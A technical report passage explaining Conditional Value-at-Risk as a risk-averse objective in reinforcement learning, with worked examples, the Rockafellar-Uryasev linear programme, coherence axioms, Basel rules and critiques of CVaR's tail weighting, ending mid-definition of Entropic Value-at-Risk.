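# Conditional Value-at-Risk as the default risk objective in reinforcement learning

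## What CVaR measures in an agent's returns

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes of an uncertain quantity, such as the worst 5%, with the percentage fixed in advance. In finance, where the measure originated, this quantity is the profit or loss on a portfolio. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, it is the total reward from one attempt at a task. Maximising CVaR instead of the ordinary average favours behaviour that does better in its worst attempts, but it usually lowers average performance.

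### Episodes, returns and the mean

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state and the reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what the word "Markov" refers to. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: given the current state, or more generally everything observed so far, it specifies an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the policy from the starting state to the end of the task, and the return is the total reward of that run:

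$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; setting it to 1 gives the plain sum.

Two runs of the same policy usually give different returns because the transitions are random and the policy's choices may be too. A policy therefore produces a distribution of returns, and ranking policies means reducing each distribution to a single number. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the mean, E[R].

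The mean weights each outcome only by its probability, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. For example, a delivery robot might have a choice of two routes. The short one earns 1 point more than the long one on 99 runs in 100, but on the remaining run the robot falls down a stairwell and ends up 90 points worse off. On average the short route is ahead by 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 90 = 0.09 points, so a policy that maximises the mean takes it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the operator. One with ten thousand cheap robots may be content with the average. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) gives the everyday example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may choose a road with a longer expected journey because it is unlikely to produce a huge delay.

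Designers of systems with safety concerns have traditionally planned for the worst case rather than the average. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describe the two attitudes as "a future of averages and a future of misfortune". Worst-case planning has worked well in aerospace, but it requires trustworthy bounds on what can go wrong, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use. CVaR belongs to a family of risk-averse objectives that fall between these two approaches.

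### The quantile and the average below it

Choose a tail level α between 0 and 1. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return, the cutoff that separates the worst α fraction from the rest:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

CVaR is the mean return on the bad side of that cutoff. When returns vary continuously, this is simply a conditional mean:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)]$$

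There is a second way to write it, as the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, regard the integral as the most fundamental form of CVaR. They explain that VaR gives the least a portfolio loses in the worst 5% of cases, which they find a strange thing to ask for, while CVaR gives the average loss in those cases. A third form, an optimisation formula by the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, did much to make CVaR practical.

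CVaR adds little when returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. VaR and CVaR then both equal the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, as *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains. At α = 0.05, the VaR is about 1.64 standard deviations below the mean and the CVaR about 2.06. Ranking policies by CVaR is therefore the same as ranking them by the mean minus a penalty for spread. The two rankings can differ when returns are lopsided, as the robot's are.

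### Ten equally likely returns

Suppose a bold policy has ten possible returns, each with probability 0.1:

−40, −10, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

Their mean is 5.2. At α = 0.2, the tail consists of the two worst outcomes. VaR is the second-worst return, −10, and CVaR is the average of the worst two, (−40 − 10) / 2 = −25. A cautious policy with returns 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 has a lower mean, 4, but a higher CVaR at the same level, 2.5. Maximising the mean therefore selects the bold policy, while maximising CVaR at α = 0.2 selects the cautious one.

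The example also shows that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. If the bold policy's worst return were −400 instead of −40, its VaR at 0.2 would still be −10, while its CVaR would fall to −205. Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR can therefore miss the danger of "naked" option positions, which carry a very small chance of extremely high losses. They add that ignoring the extreme tail can be an advantage when estimates of it are poor.

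At α = 0.25 the arithmetic is less tidy, because a quarter of ten outcomes is two and a half. CVaR takes the worst two returns whole and half of the third:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25} = \frac{0.1 \times (-40) + 0.1 \times (-10) + 0.05 \times 4}{0.25} = -19.2$$

The three returns therefore get weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Sarykalin and colleagues get the same weights in an example with six equally likely losses. They warn that, "contrary to popular belief", CVaR is not always the average of the outcomes beyond VaR.

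The conditional mean gives a different answer here. VaR at 0.25 is 4, and three of the ten returns are at or below 4, so the conditional mean is (−40 − 10 + 4) / 3, or about −15.3, which is the average of the worst 30%. Counting only returns strictly below 4 gives −25, the average of the worst 20%. Neither figure is the average of the worst 25%, because that cutoff includes only half of the 10% probability at 4, and a conditional mean must include all of it or none.

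| Tail level α | VaR | Mean of returns at or below VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| 0.20 | −10 | −25 | −25 |
| 0.21 | 4 | −15.3 | −23.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −15.3 | −19.2 |
| 0.30 | 4 | −15.3 | −15.3 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Between α = 0.20 and α = 0.21 the conditional mean leaps by almost ten points, though the tail has grown by one part in a hundred. CVaR moves by 1.4. Acerbi and Tasche single out this continuity in α as a property that neither VaR nor the conditional mean shares. Their general formula, with the sign turned round to suit returns and q standing for VaR, makes the repair explicit:

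$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R\,\mathbf{1}_{\{R \le q\}}] - q\,\big(P(R \le q) - \alpha\big)\Big)$$

The first term sums the returns at or below the cutoff, each multiplied by its probability, which gives −4.6 in the example at α = 0.25. The second term removes the contribution of the surplus probability, here 0.05 at a return of 4, which leaves −4.8. Dividing by 0.25 gives −19.2 again. A continuous distribution has no surplus, so the formula reduces to the conditional mean.

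This matters in practice because a finite sample of returns is always discrete, even when the underlying distribution is continuous. The abstract of *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* gives scenario models and finite sampling as the reason discrete distributions deserve attention. In a training batch of 50 episodes, the tail at α = 0.05 is 2.5 episodes, so an implementation has to either round that number or count one episode at half weight.

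Discrete returns also make the quantile ambiguous. At α = 0.2, any number from −10 to 4 separates the worst two returns from the other eight. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik) uses the lower end of this range, as the formula above does. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the upper end, which would make VaR the third-worst return, 4, but then assumes continuous returns, where the two ends coincide. CVaR is −25 under either choice because the two quantiles differ only at isolated levels, which don't affect the integral.

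### From the mean to the worst case

Raising α brings better outcomes into the average, so CVaR can only rise or stay the same. At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR equals the mean. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. With finitely many outcomes, CVaR equals the worst return once α is small enough. In the ten-return example, it is −40 for every α up to 0.1. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes the worst case as reasonably the most risk-averse measure, because it ignores every other feature of the distribution. Changing α therefore moves CVaR between the two attitudes that Wang and Chapman contrast.

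CVaR is also never higher than VaR at the same level, since it averages quantiles that are no better than the cutoff. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses this to show that if a policy's CVaR at 0.05 is zero or more, the chance of a negative return is at most 5%. The reverse does not hold, because a policy can have negative returns less than 5% of the time and still have a very low CVaR if those returns are negative enough.

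### Signs, tail levels and names

From here on, higher returns are better and α is the size of the tail, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5% and a higher CVaR is better. Lim and Malik use this convention, as do Luo and Delage, but many papers do not. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with rewards but places the cutoff at the 1 − α quantile, so its α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) minimises costs, averages the upper tail and sets α very close to 1. Acerbi and Tasche start from profits but negate the result, so they would report the bold policy's −25 as a shortfall of 25.

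A single paper can mix the two conventions for α. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the costs above the 1 − α quantile, which makes α the tail fraction, then a few lines later gives weights in which the tail fraction is 1 − α. Sarykalin and colleagues use α as the confidence level for losses, but print the integral from 0 to α where their convention needs α to 1. A quick way to tell which convention a formula uses is to find the value of α that gives the plain mean. If it is 1, α is the tail fraction.

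CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which introduced the term CVaR, lists mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as further synonyms, and some authors say superquantile. Acerbi and Tasche use "tail conditional expectation" for the conditional mean in the third column of the table, which can differ from CVaR when the tail level splits a lump of probability, as it does at α = 0.25. They preferred "expected shortfall" partly because the word "conditional" can cause confusion between the two.

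In this report, "CVaR" without a qualifier means static CVaR, which applies the risk measure once to the return of the whole episode. Nested CVaR applies it at every step.

### In what sense CVaR is the default

CVaR is the default in the sense that researchers tend to use it when an agent must avoid bad outcomes and the application doesn't require another measure. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) is an example. Its method would work with any coherent risk measure, meaning any that satisfies a standard set of four axioms, and the stated reason for testing it with CVaR is that CVaR is common and easy to interpret. The same passage acknowledges that CVaR considers only the α portion of the distribution, and the experiments include a second measure that considers all of it.

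Other descriptions of the field also present CVaR as widely used. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, call VaR and CVaR "pervasive" in risk-averse reinforcement learning and note the standing of such measures in banking regulation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) names variance, VaR and CVaR as the most common risk measures in its area and cites uses of CVaR in healthcare, inventory control and robotics. Ni's doctoral thesis (2025) contrasts the alternative measure it introduces with "the conventional" CVaR. *Burning RED* (2024) attributes CVaR's recent popularity partly to its coherence. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (September 2026) attributes the popularity to interpretability, though it wrongly lists VaR as a coherent measure.

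These statements come from researchers describing their own field, several of whom were presenting a CVaR method, and not from a count of papers. However, Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state that the most frequently used measure in risk-sensitive control, finance and operations research is exponential reward, which passes the return through an exponential function before averaging and goes back to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972. Luo and Delage list CVaR as one of six common measures. The evidence therefore supports the claim that CVaR is the usual way to express concern about the bad tail of the return in reinforcement learning, but not in the study of risk at large.

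## 1999 to 2002: coherence and the linear programme

By the late 1990s VaR was a popular measure of market risk, and regulators had written it into their rules. One criticism was that it does not account for the size of losses beyond the cutoff. Heath made two others in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a 1999 talk. He wrote that VaR can discourage diversification and that a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. VaR was also hard for portfolio managers to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which VaR, calculated from a list of scenarios, had several local optima as a function of the portfolio, so a search could stop at a poor one.

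### Four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have and called the measures that have them coherent. Heath was one of the four authors. Write ρ(R) for the risk of a position with return R, so that a higher ρ is worse. One can read ρ as the capital a regulator would ask the owner to hold. The axioms are:

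- Monotonicity: if R is at least as high as S whatever happens, then ρ(R) ≤ ρ(S).
- Translation invariance: a sure gain of c lowers the risk by exactly c, so ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) − c.
- Positive homogeneity: scaling a position scales its risk, so ρ(λR) = λρ(R) for λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: two positions together are no riskier than the sum of the two apart, so ρ(R + S) ≤ ρ(R) + ρ(S).

Some familiar measures are not coherent. For example, "mean minus one standard deviation" violates monotonicity. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 9.95, so its score is about −8.95. Having no ticket scores 0, which is higher, even though the ticket can never leave its owner worse off. Positive homogeneity is more debatable, since a very large position may be harder to sell than a small one. Sarykalin and colleagues describe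 an extended definition of coherence, due to Rockafellar, that leaves it out.

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity, and both of Heath's complaints stem from this failure. If a risk measure is subadditive, a bank can give each trading desk its own limit and know that its total risk won't exceed the sum of those limits. With VaR, the bank's total risk can far exceed that sum even when every desk is within its limit.

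### Two loans

Suppose a bank has 100 to lend and two possible borrowers. Each borrower defaults with probability 0.04, independently of the other, and repays nothing; otherwise the borrower repays the loan with 5% interest. The bank can lend everything to one borrower or 50 to each, and the expected gain is 0.8 either way.

With a single borrower, the chance of a loss is 4%. That is below α = 0.05, so VaR is the ordinary gain of 5. With two borrowers, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above α. One default loses 50 and the other loan earns 2.5, so VaR drops to −47.5, and by this measure the bank should lend all its money to one borrower.

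CVaR reverses the ranking. The worst 5% of outcomes for the single loan consists of the 4% in which the borrower defaults and 1% in which the borrower repays:

$$\frac{0.04 \times (-100) + 0.01 \times 5}{0.05} = -79$$

For the split loan it consists of the 0.16% in which both default and 4.84% in which one does:

$$\frac{0.0016 \times (-100) + 0.0484 \times (-47.5)}{0.05} \approx -49.2$$

| At α = 0.05 | VaR | Mean of returns at or below VaR | CVaR |
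|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to one borrower | 5 | 0.8 | −79 |
| 50 to each of two | −47.5 | −48.6 | −49.2 |

The middle column shows that the plain conditional mean fails in the same way as VaR. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* says that the lack of coherence of such conditional means "does not seem to be widely appreciated". CVaR is coherent because it takes exactly 5% of the probability, splitting an outcome where necessary.

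The example depends on the tail level. At α = 0.03 the single loan's VaR is −100 and the split loan's is still −47.5, so VaR also favours splitting. VaR favours the single loan at 5% because 5% lies between the two probabilities of loss. When returns are normally distributed and the tail level is small, VaR does not penalise diversification. The objection is that VaR does not guarantee this in general, and the guarantee matters for loans, options and other positions with rare large losses.

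### The threshold formula

A risk measure could be coherent and still be impractical to use. Artzner and colleagues had suggested a coherent replacement for VaR, the "worst conditional expectation", but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) dismisses it as impractical because it can be calculated only in very narrow circumstances. Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied a formula that made CVaR easy to calculate and optimise. Their draft is dated September 1999, and the paper was published in 2000. It covered only continuous losses, and the 2002 paper extended the result to all distributions.

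Turned round to suit returns, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{y}\Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - R)_+\big] \Big\}$$

where y is a threshold that may be any number, and (y − R)₊ is the shortfall: y − R if the return is below y, and zero otherwise. The proof only needs the slope of the expression in braces.

Raise y by a small amount δ. The first term rises by δ. The shortfall grows by δ in every outcome at or below y and stays at zero in the others, so its mean grows by δ × P(R ≤ y). The slope is therefore

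$$1 - \frac{P(R \le y)}{\alpha}$$

The curve's slope is positive while P(R ≤ y), the probability of an outcome at or below the threshold y, is less than α, and negative once it exceeds α. This probability never falls as y rises, so the slope never increases and the curve is concave, with a single peak or a flat top. The peak is where P(R ≤ y) reaches α, which is the definition of VaR.

To find the height of the peak, write q for VaR and put y = q:

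$$q - \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(q\,P(R \le q) - \mathbb{E}[R\,\mathbf{1}_{\{R \le q\}}]\Big) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R\,\mathbf{1}_{\{R \le q\}}] - q\,\big(P(R \le q) - \alpha\big)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is Acerbi and Tasche's general formula for CVaR.

The bold policy, whose ten equally likely returns range from −40 to 20, provides a check of the formula at α = 0.25. With a threshold of 4, the two worst episodes have shortfalls of 44 and 14, so the mean shortfall over all ten is 5.8 and the result is 4 − 5.8/0.25 = −19.2, as before. Thresholds of −10 and 8 give lower values, −22 and −20. At α = 0.2, every threshold from −10 to 4 gives the maximum value, −25.

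The formula also explains why CVaR is more stable than VaR. CVaR is the height of the peak, and VaR is its position. A slight change in the portfolio changes the height only slightly, but it can move the position from one end of a nearly flat top to the other. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* calls this the fundamental reason the two measures differ.

### From formula to linear programme

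Now let the return depend on a decision x, such as the shares of a portfolio in n assets. Maximising CVaR means maximising over x a quantity that is itself a maximum over y, and the two searches can run together:

$$\max_{x}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R(x)) = \max_{x,\,y}\Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - R(x))_+\big] \Big\}$$

No step requires finding the quantile first or sorting the outcomes. The best y comes out as a by-product.

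Suppose there are N scenarios, where scenario s has probability p_s and asset i returns r_is. The portfolio's return in scenario s is the sum of x_i r_is over the assets, so y minus that return is linear in x and y together. The larger of zero and a linear function is convex, and so is a weighted average of convex functions if the weights are fixed. Subtracting a convex function from y leaves a concave one, so the objective is jointly concave in x and y. Every local maximum is therefore a global one, and CVaR, which is the objective maximised over y, is concave in x.

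One more step removes the kink at zero. Give each scenario a slack variable z_s to stand for its shortfall:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,y,\,z}\quad & y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{s=1}^{N} p_s z_s \\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_s \ge y - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i r_{is}, \qquad z_s \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i
\end{aligned}$$

The objective increases with each z_s, so the solver sets each one to the larger of zero and the actual shortfall. The problem is now linear, with n + N + 1 variables, and a required average return or a trading limit can be added as another linear constraint. Uryasev states in the lecture slides *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)* that the method can handle over a million instruments and scenarios.

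### Two assets, five scenarios

With α = 0.4 and five equally likely scenarios, CVaR is the average of the two worst returns. Asset A has a higher mean return than asset B (2.6 against 1), but its return is terrible in one scenario.

| Scenario | Asset A | Asset B | 25% A, 75% B | Slack z_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 | −5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
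| 5 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Let w be the share in A. For w below 0.25, the two worst scenarios are 2 and 4, and their average is −4 + 10w. Above 0.25, scenario 1 replaces scenario 4 and the average is 1 − 10w. The two lines meet at w = 0.25, where CVaR peaks at −1.5. CVaR is −4 when holding only B and −9 when holding only A. The linear programme gives the same answer with y = 2 and a single non-zero slack: 2 − (0.2 × 7)/0.4 = −1.5. This protection lowers the mean from 2.6 to 1.4.

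VaR, here the second-worst return, also peaks at w = 0.25, with a value of 2. It then falls to −4 at w = 0.5 and rises again to −2 at w = 1. A local search starting with 80% in A would move everything into A, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR.

At the optimum, scenarios 1 and 4 tie at the cutoff, and the tail includes half of their combined probability. Such ties are common because the solution of a linear programme tends to lie where several constraints meet. Uryasev's slides give a larger example, a portfolio of 30 stocks that tracks the S&P 100 index. In one run on 600 days of data, with a 10% tail of 60 days, 54 days were worse than the cutoff and 14 tied at it, so the tail included the 54 days and 6 days' worth of weight from the 14.

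In the tracking study, Uryasev minimised the average deviation from the index while limiting the CVaR of underperformance, and then followed the portfolio on new data. As he tightened the limit from 2% to 0.1%, the average deviation on the original data doubled, from 0.72% to 1.48%. Over the next 100 days, it fell from 2.73% to 0.80%, and the CVaR of underperformance fell from 4.89% to 1.89%, which was still about 19 times the limit. Uryasev adds that the fall in average deviation did not appear in some other datasets.

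Other advantages of CVaR over VaR look weaker in later work. Uryasev's slides list stable statistical estimates among CVaR's strengths, but Sarykalin and colleagues, including Uryasev, wrote in 2008 that VaR estimates are more stable, which can give VaR better results on new data. They also reported that a commercial package could by then optimise VaR with thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of scenarios. CVaR was also not the only objective with a linear programme, as Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier ones for mean absolute deviation and for the worst case. CVaR appealed because it combined coherence, an adjustable degree of caution and a linear programme.

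### The adversary's version

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. For a fixed portfolio with return R_s in scenario s, attach a price q_s ≥ 0 to the constraint z_s ≥ y − R_s and add the priced constraints to the objective. Collecting terms gives

$$y\Big(1 - \sum_s q_s\Big) + \sum_s z_s\Big(q_s - \frac{p_s}{\alpha}\Big) + \sum_s q_s R_s$$

This is an upper bound on the original objective, but a useful one only if no choice of y or z can make it infinite. Since y can take either sign, the prices must add up to 1. Since z_s can be arbitrarily large, q_s can't exceed p_s/α. What remains is the last sum, and the tightest bound is its minimum:

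$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{q}\Big\{\sum_s q_s R_s \;:\; \sum_s q_s = 1,\ \ 0 \le q_s \le \frac{p_s}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

The dual variables of the linear programme are a new set of probabilities. CVaR is the expected return under the worst probabilities an adversary can choose, if it can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by the full amount until the new probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0.05 the cap is 20, which also limits how much a very rare disaster can count. For the single loan, the adversary raises the chance of default from 4% to 80%, so the CVaR is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 5 = −79.

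In the five-scenario problem the cap is 2.5, so no scenario's probability can exceed 0.5. If scenario 2 has probability 0.5 and scenarios 1 and 4 have 0.25 each, assets A and B both have an expected return of −1.5. Every mix of the two then has the same expected return, so none can have a CVaR above −1.5. This confirms, without a search through the alternatives, that the 25/75 portfolio is optimal.

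Subadditivity, the fourth axiom, also follows from the adversary's choice of probabilities. The adversary must choose one probability assignment for two positions held together, but can choose the worst assignment for each when they are held separately. The combined CVaR is therefore at least the sum of the two CVaRs, which is subadditivity with the sign reversed. Artzner and colleagues showed that coherent measures in general arise as the worst expected result over a set of probability assignments. For CVaR, that set contains every assignment within the 1/α cap.

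### Basel's adoption of expected shortfall

Banking regulation followed a decade later. In July 2009, after the losses of the financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, substantially raised the capital requirements for trading. A wider set of proposals followed in May 2012 (Basel Committee, *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements*, 2012). One was to move from VaR to expected shortfall (Basel Committee, *Fundamental review of the trading book*, 2012), because expected shortfall "better captures 'tail risk'" (reproduced in beSpacific, *Fundamental review of the trading book*). The Committee published a standard in January 2016 and replaced it in January 2019 (Basel Committee, *Revisions to market risk disclosure requirements*).

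The version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* in force in August 2026 took effect on 1 January 2023. Banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall every day at the 97.5th percentile, which is α = 0.025 in the convention used here. They must calibrate it to the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. For normal returns, the 97.5% shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations from the mean, almost the same as the 2.33 for the 99% VaR of the older rules. The two measures differ more when the tail is heavier than normal.

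The rules also limit the credit a bank gets for diversification. The capital requirement for the risks a bank can model is the average of its bank-wide expected shortfall and the sum of its separate expected shortfalls for interest rates, equities and other classes of risk. When gains and losses add up across the classes, subadditivity, which coherence requires, ensures that the sum is at least as large as the bank-wide figure, so the bank gets credit for only half of its apparent diversification.

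Basel standards take effect through national rules, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes implementation of the wider package across the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented. The Committee endorsed CVaR for measuring the risk of a portfolio that a bank already holds, which has no bearing on whether CVaR is a good objective for choosing actions.

### When the decision changes the odds

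The linear programme assumes that the investor's choice of x does not affect the scenario probabilities p_s. Buying a share, for example, does not make a market crash more likely. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* states this assumption at the start of its theory and adds that, although one can relax it for some purposes, it is "essential for key results about convexity" behind the linear programmes.

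A reinforcement learning agent breaks this assumption. Its policy determines which states it visits, and so how likely each episode is. The simplest case is an agent that makes one choice, taking action A with probability θ and action B otherwise. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\theta\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[(y - R)_+\big] + (1 - \theta)\,\mathbb{E}_B\big[(y - R)_+\big]\Big)$$

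For any fixed y this is a straight line in θ. CVaR is the maximum of these lines at each θ, so it is convex in θ, and randomising between two actions can never give a higher CVaR than the better action alone. Blending two assets in a portfolio can give a higher CVaR than either asset alone, because CVaR is concave in the portfolio weights.

For the two assets above, a portfolio with 25% in A and 75% in B has a CVaR of −1.5. An agent that puts everything into A with probability 0.25 and everything into B with probability 0.75 has a CVaR of −5.25, which is worse than choosing B every time. The portfolio averages the two returns within each scenario, so B's gain offsets A's loss, whereas the agent receives only one of the two returns. The diversification argument for coherence therefore does not apply to an agent that randomises between its actions.

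Over many steps, the probability of an episode is a product of action and transition probabilities, and CVaR is generally neither concave nor convex in the policy's parameters. The threshold formula still holds for each policy, with y still a single number, but a local optimum is no longer guaranteed to be global. The gradient must also include the policy's effect on the probabilities, a term that the portfolio problem does not have.

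## How CVaR weights catastrophes rarer than its tail level

In the adversarial version of CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. This cap is the same for a mild disappointment as for a disaster that ends the whole operation. Objections to this treatment of the tail appeared in insurance and finance from 2001 onwards, as CVaR was becoming more widely used there. Like most of that literature, the examples in this section use losses, so a higher number is worse.

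### Equal weights inside the tail

CVaR is an average of quantiles, so a full description of it only needs the weight of each quantile. Carlo Acerbi studied such averages in general in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001), a preprint whose journal version is *Spectral measures of risk* (2002). Let u run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, and let φ(u) be the weight at u. For returns, a spectral risk measure is

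$$M_\varphi(R) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

Acerbi proved that such an average, with its sign reversed so that higher means riskier, is coherent exactly when φ is never negative, never increases with u and integrates to 1. He summarizes this as "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases", although equal weights also satisfy the condition. To show that the condition is necessary, he constructed two positions whose combined risk exceeds the sum of their separate risks whenever φ gives a worse slice of the distribution less weight than the better slice next to it.

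For CVaR the weight function is a single flat step:

$$\varphi(u) = \begin{cases} 1/\alpha & \text{if } u \le \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } u > \alpha \end{cases}$$

At α = 0.05, CVaR gives every quantile in the worst 5% a weight of 20, so the worst outcome has the same weight as the one at the cutoff.

Acerbi did not call this a defect. He thought CVaR might not satisfy an investor who cares about outcomes above the cutoff, but he saw no financial reason to prefer or reject any admissible weight function. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2011), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, wanted the weights to rise strictly with the loss. This rules out CVaR, which in their view makes no allowance for the user's aversion to risk. CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough* (2014) makes the narrower claim that a user of CVaR is risk-neutral between better and worse outcomes beyond the cutoff.

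The drop in weight at the cutoff makes CVaR risk-averse overall, but if two policies have the same quantiles above the cutoff and differ only below it, CVaR ranks them exactly as the mean does. The usual arguments for CVaR over VaR don't specifically support equal weights within the tail. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* presents CVaR as a convincing alternative to VaR, then notes that all spectral risk measures share the properties it lists.

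### Wang's two portfolios

Shaun Wang, an actuary at the reinsurer SCOR, objected more directly. In *A Risk Measure That Goes Beyond Coherence* (Wang, 2001) he argued that coherence is not enough, since both VaR and CVaR (he calls it Tail-VaR) ignore useful information in a large part of the loss distribution. A longer paper from 2002, *A Set of New Methods and Tools for Enterprise Risk Capital Management*, adds that CVaR "does not properly adjust for extreme low-frequency and high-severity losses". His example is a pair of portfolios, compared at α = 0.01:

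| | Loss of 0 | Loss of 1 | Largest loss | CVaR | Wang's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 60% | 39.5% | 5, with probability 0.5% | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Portfolio B | 60% | 39.8% | 11, with probability 0.2% | 3.00 | 3.89 |

In the tail of portfolio A, half the losses are 5 and half are 1. In the tail of portfolio B, one fifth are 11 and four fifths are 1. Both tails average 3, and the portfolios' overall means are also equal, at 0.42. Wang thinks most prudent people would consider B riskier.

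His replacement changes the probabilities before taking the mean. If G(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x, and Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, the new probability is

$$G^*(x) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(x)) + \lambda\big), \qquad \lambda = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha)$$

At α = 0.01, λ is about 2.33. The transform raises the chance of A's largest loss from 0.5% to about 40%, a factor of 80, and the chance of B's from 0.2% to about 29%, a factor of 145. CVaR multiplies both by 100. Wang's multiplier is larger for rarer losses, which is why the transform distinguishes the two portfolios. The transform is also coherent, so a user can get a different answer from CVaR's without giving up the four axioms.

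### A catastrophe once in 10,000 episodes

The effect is easier to see with only two outcomes. Suppose an episode ends in a loss of L with probability p, which is smaller than α, and otherwise in a smaller loss of l. The worst α fraction then contains every catastrophe, and ordinary episodes fill the remaining α − p:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{pL + (\alpha - p)\,l}{\alpha} = l + \frac{p}{\alpha}\,(L - l)$$

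If p = 0.0001, L = 1000, l = 10 and α = 0.05, the mean loss is 10 + 0.0001 × 990, or about 10.1, the CVaR is 10 + 0.002 × 990 = 11.98, and the worst-case loss is 1000. CVaR therefore gives a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe the same weight that the mean would give a 1-in-500 one.

A policy that loses 12.5 in every episode has a CVaR of 12.5 at every tail level, so at α = 0.05 an agent that optimises CVaR should choose the policy with the catastrophe instead. The mean gives the same ranking, with a wider margin.

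CVaR depends on p and the excess loss L − l only through their product, so halving the probability and doubling the excess leaves it at 11.98. A policy that loses 9,910 in one episode in 100,000 also has a CVaR of 11.98, as does one that loses 11.98 in one episode in 20.

Once p reaches α, the tail contains only catastrophes, so CVaR equals L and does not change as p increases further. A policy that loses 1000 in 5% of episodes has the same CVaR as one that loses 1000 in half of them, although their mean losses are 59.5 and 505 respectively.

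### Entropic Value-at-Risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced a more cautious coherent measure, Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR), in 2011. For a loss X, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, define it as

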